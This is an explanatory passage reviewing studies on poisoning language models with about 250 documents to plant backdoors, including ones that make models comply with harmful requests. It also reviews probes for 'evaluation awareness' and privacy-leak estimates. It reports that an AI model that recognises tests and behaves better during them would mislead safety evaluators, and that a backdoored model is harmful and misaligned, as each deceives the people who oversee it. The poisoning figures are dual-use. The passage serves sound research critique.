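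Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether larger models need more poisoned documents to learn a backdoor. The backdoor was fairly harmless and made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000.

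| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Someone who tested only the smallest model and assumed that an attacker needs the same share of the training text at every model size would have overestimated the number of documents needed at 13 billion parameters by a factor of more than 20. Earlier work had assumed that attackers controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model here would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

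The larger models trained on more text. The extra clean text might have weakened the backdoor while the larger networks learned more from each bad document, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To separate them, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The number of bad documents still mattered much more than their share of the training text.

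They found the same pattern when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model from OpenAI. This time the backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Nobody has repeated the pretraining experiment in a frontier model. The largest run used 260 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions developers now use. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant over a 22-fold range of data, but it could still rise with more data. More complicated harmful behaviours might also need more examples. The experiments don't show whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model partway through its training and then continued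 with clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

### Can small models recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave better during tests, which would make safety evaluations misleading. Researchers usually measure it with a probe. They average a model's hidden states on prompts labelled as tests, subtract the average on prompts labelled as ordinary use, and check whether the resulting direction separates new prompts of the two kinds. The probe's score, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary-use prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

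*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that models' awareness of being tested rises with size along a power law, based on 15 open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues say this trend could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. But they left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because these didn't follow the trend, and suspected that Qwen had already seen test material. Apart from Gemma 3, each remaining family had only one or two sizes, so the effect of size was hard to separate from other differences between families.

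In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) compared more model sizes within families and included Qwen, after two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

| Model | Parameters | Probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
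|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 52% |

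The power law doesn't hold within these families. As the models get larger, Qwen's probe scores rise, fall and partly recover, while Gemma's fall steadily. The highest probe score came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama that did no better than guessing when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions. Size seemed to affect which layer the information was easiest to read from. In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer was near the end of the smaller networks (except the smallest Qwen) and much earlier in the largest ones.

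A high probe score only means the hidden state differs between two sets of prompts. The difference could come from wording, and the model may never use it. Both studies also report each model's best layer, and choosing the best of many layers raises the score. Neither study shows a model changing its behaviour because it has recognised a test, and neither includes a closed frontier model. Small models are useful for improving the probes, but these results give no sound basis for predicting how a frontier model will behave when it suspects a test.

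### When fine-tuning stands in for pretraining

Privacy studies can give misleading results even when they use full-size models. König and colleagues warn that repeatedly fine-tuning a finished model on private text overstates how much the model would leak after pretraining.

Suppose someone's address appears once in a pretraining run of a trillion tokens. A researcher who fine-tunes the finished model on the page containing it for ten passes will overestimate the leak, because the model has seen the page repeatedly and has had no time to forget it. A developer who trusts that estimate may give up performance for protection the model doesn't need.

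The warning rests on earlier experiments and theory, and König and colleagues don't give a factor for correcting existing estimates. The effect of timing may also vary with the kind of leak. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the passages the model could recite were spread evenly over training, perhaps because many occur more than once in the data.

Pretraining a small model on the private text just once would avoid the repeated exposure, but a small model would probably understate the leak, because the 70-million-parameter Pythia had memorised only a fifth of the passages that the 12-billion-parameter one had. Resuming a large model's pretraining from a saved checkpoint, with the private text mixed in once, would come closer to the real case. Researchers would still have to keep training on ordinary text long enough to see how much the model forgets.
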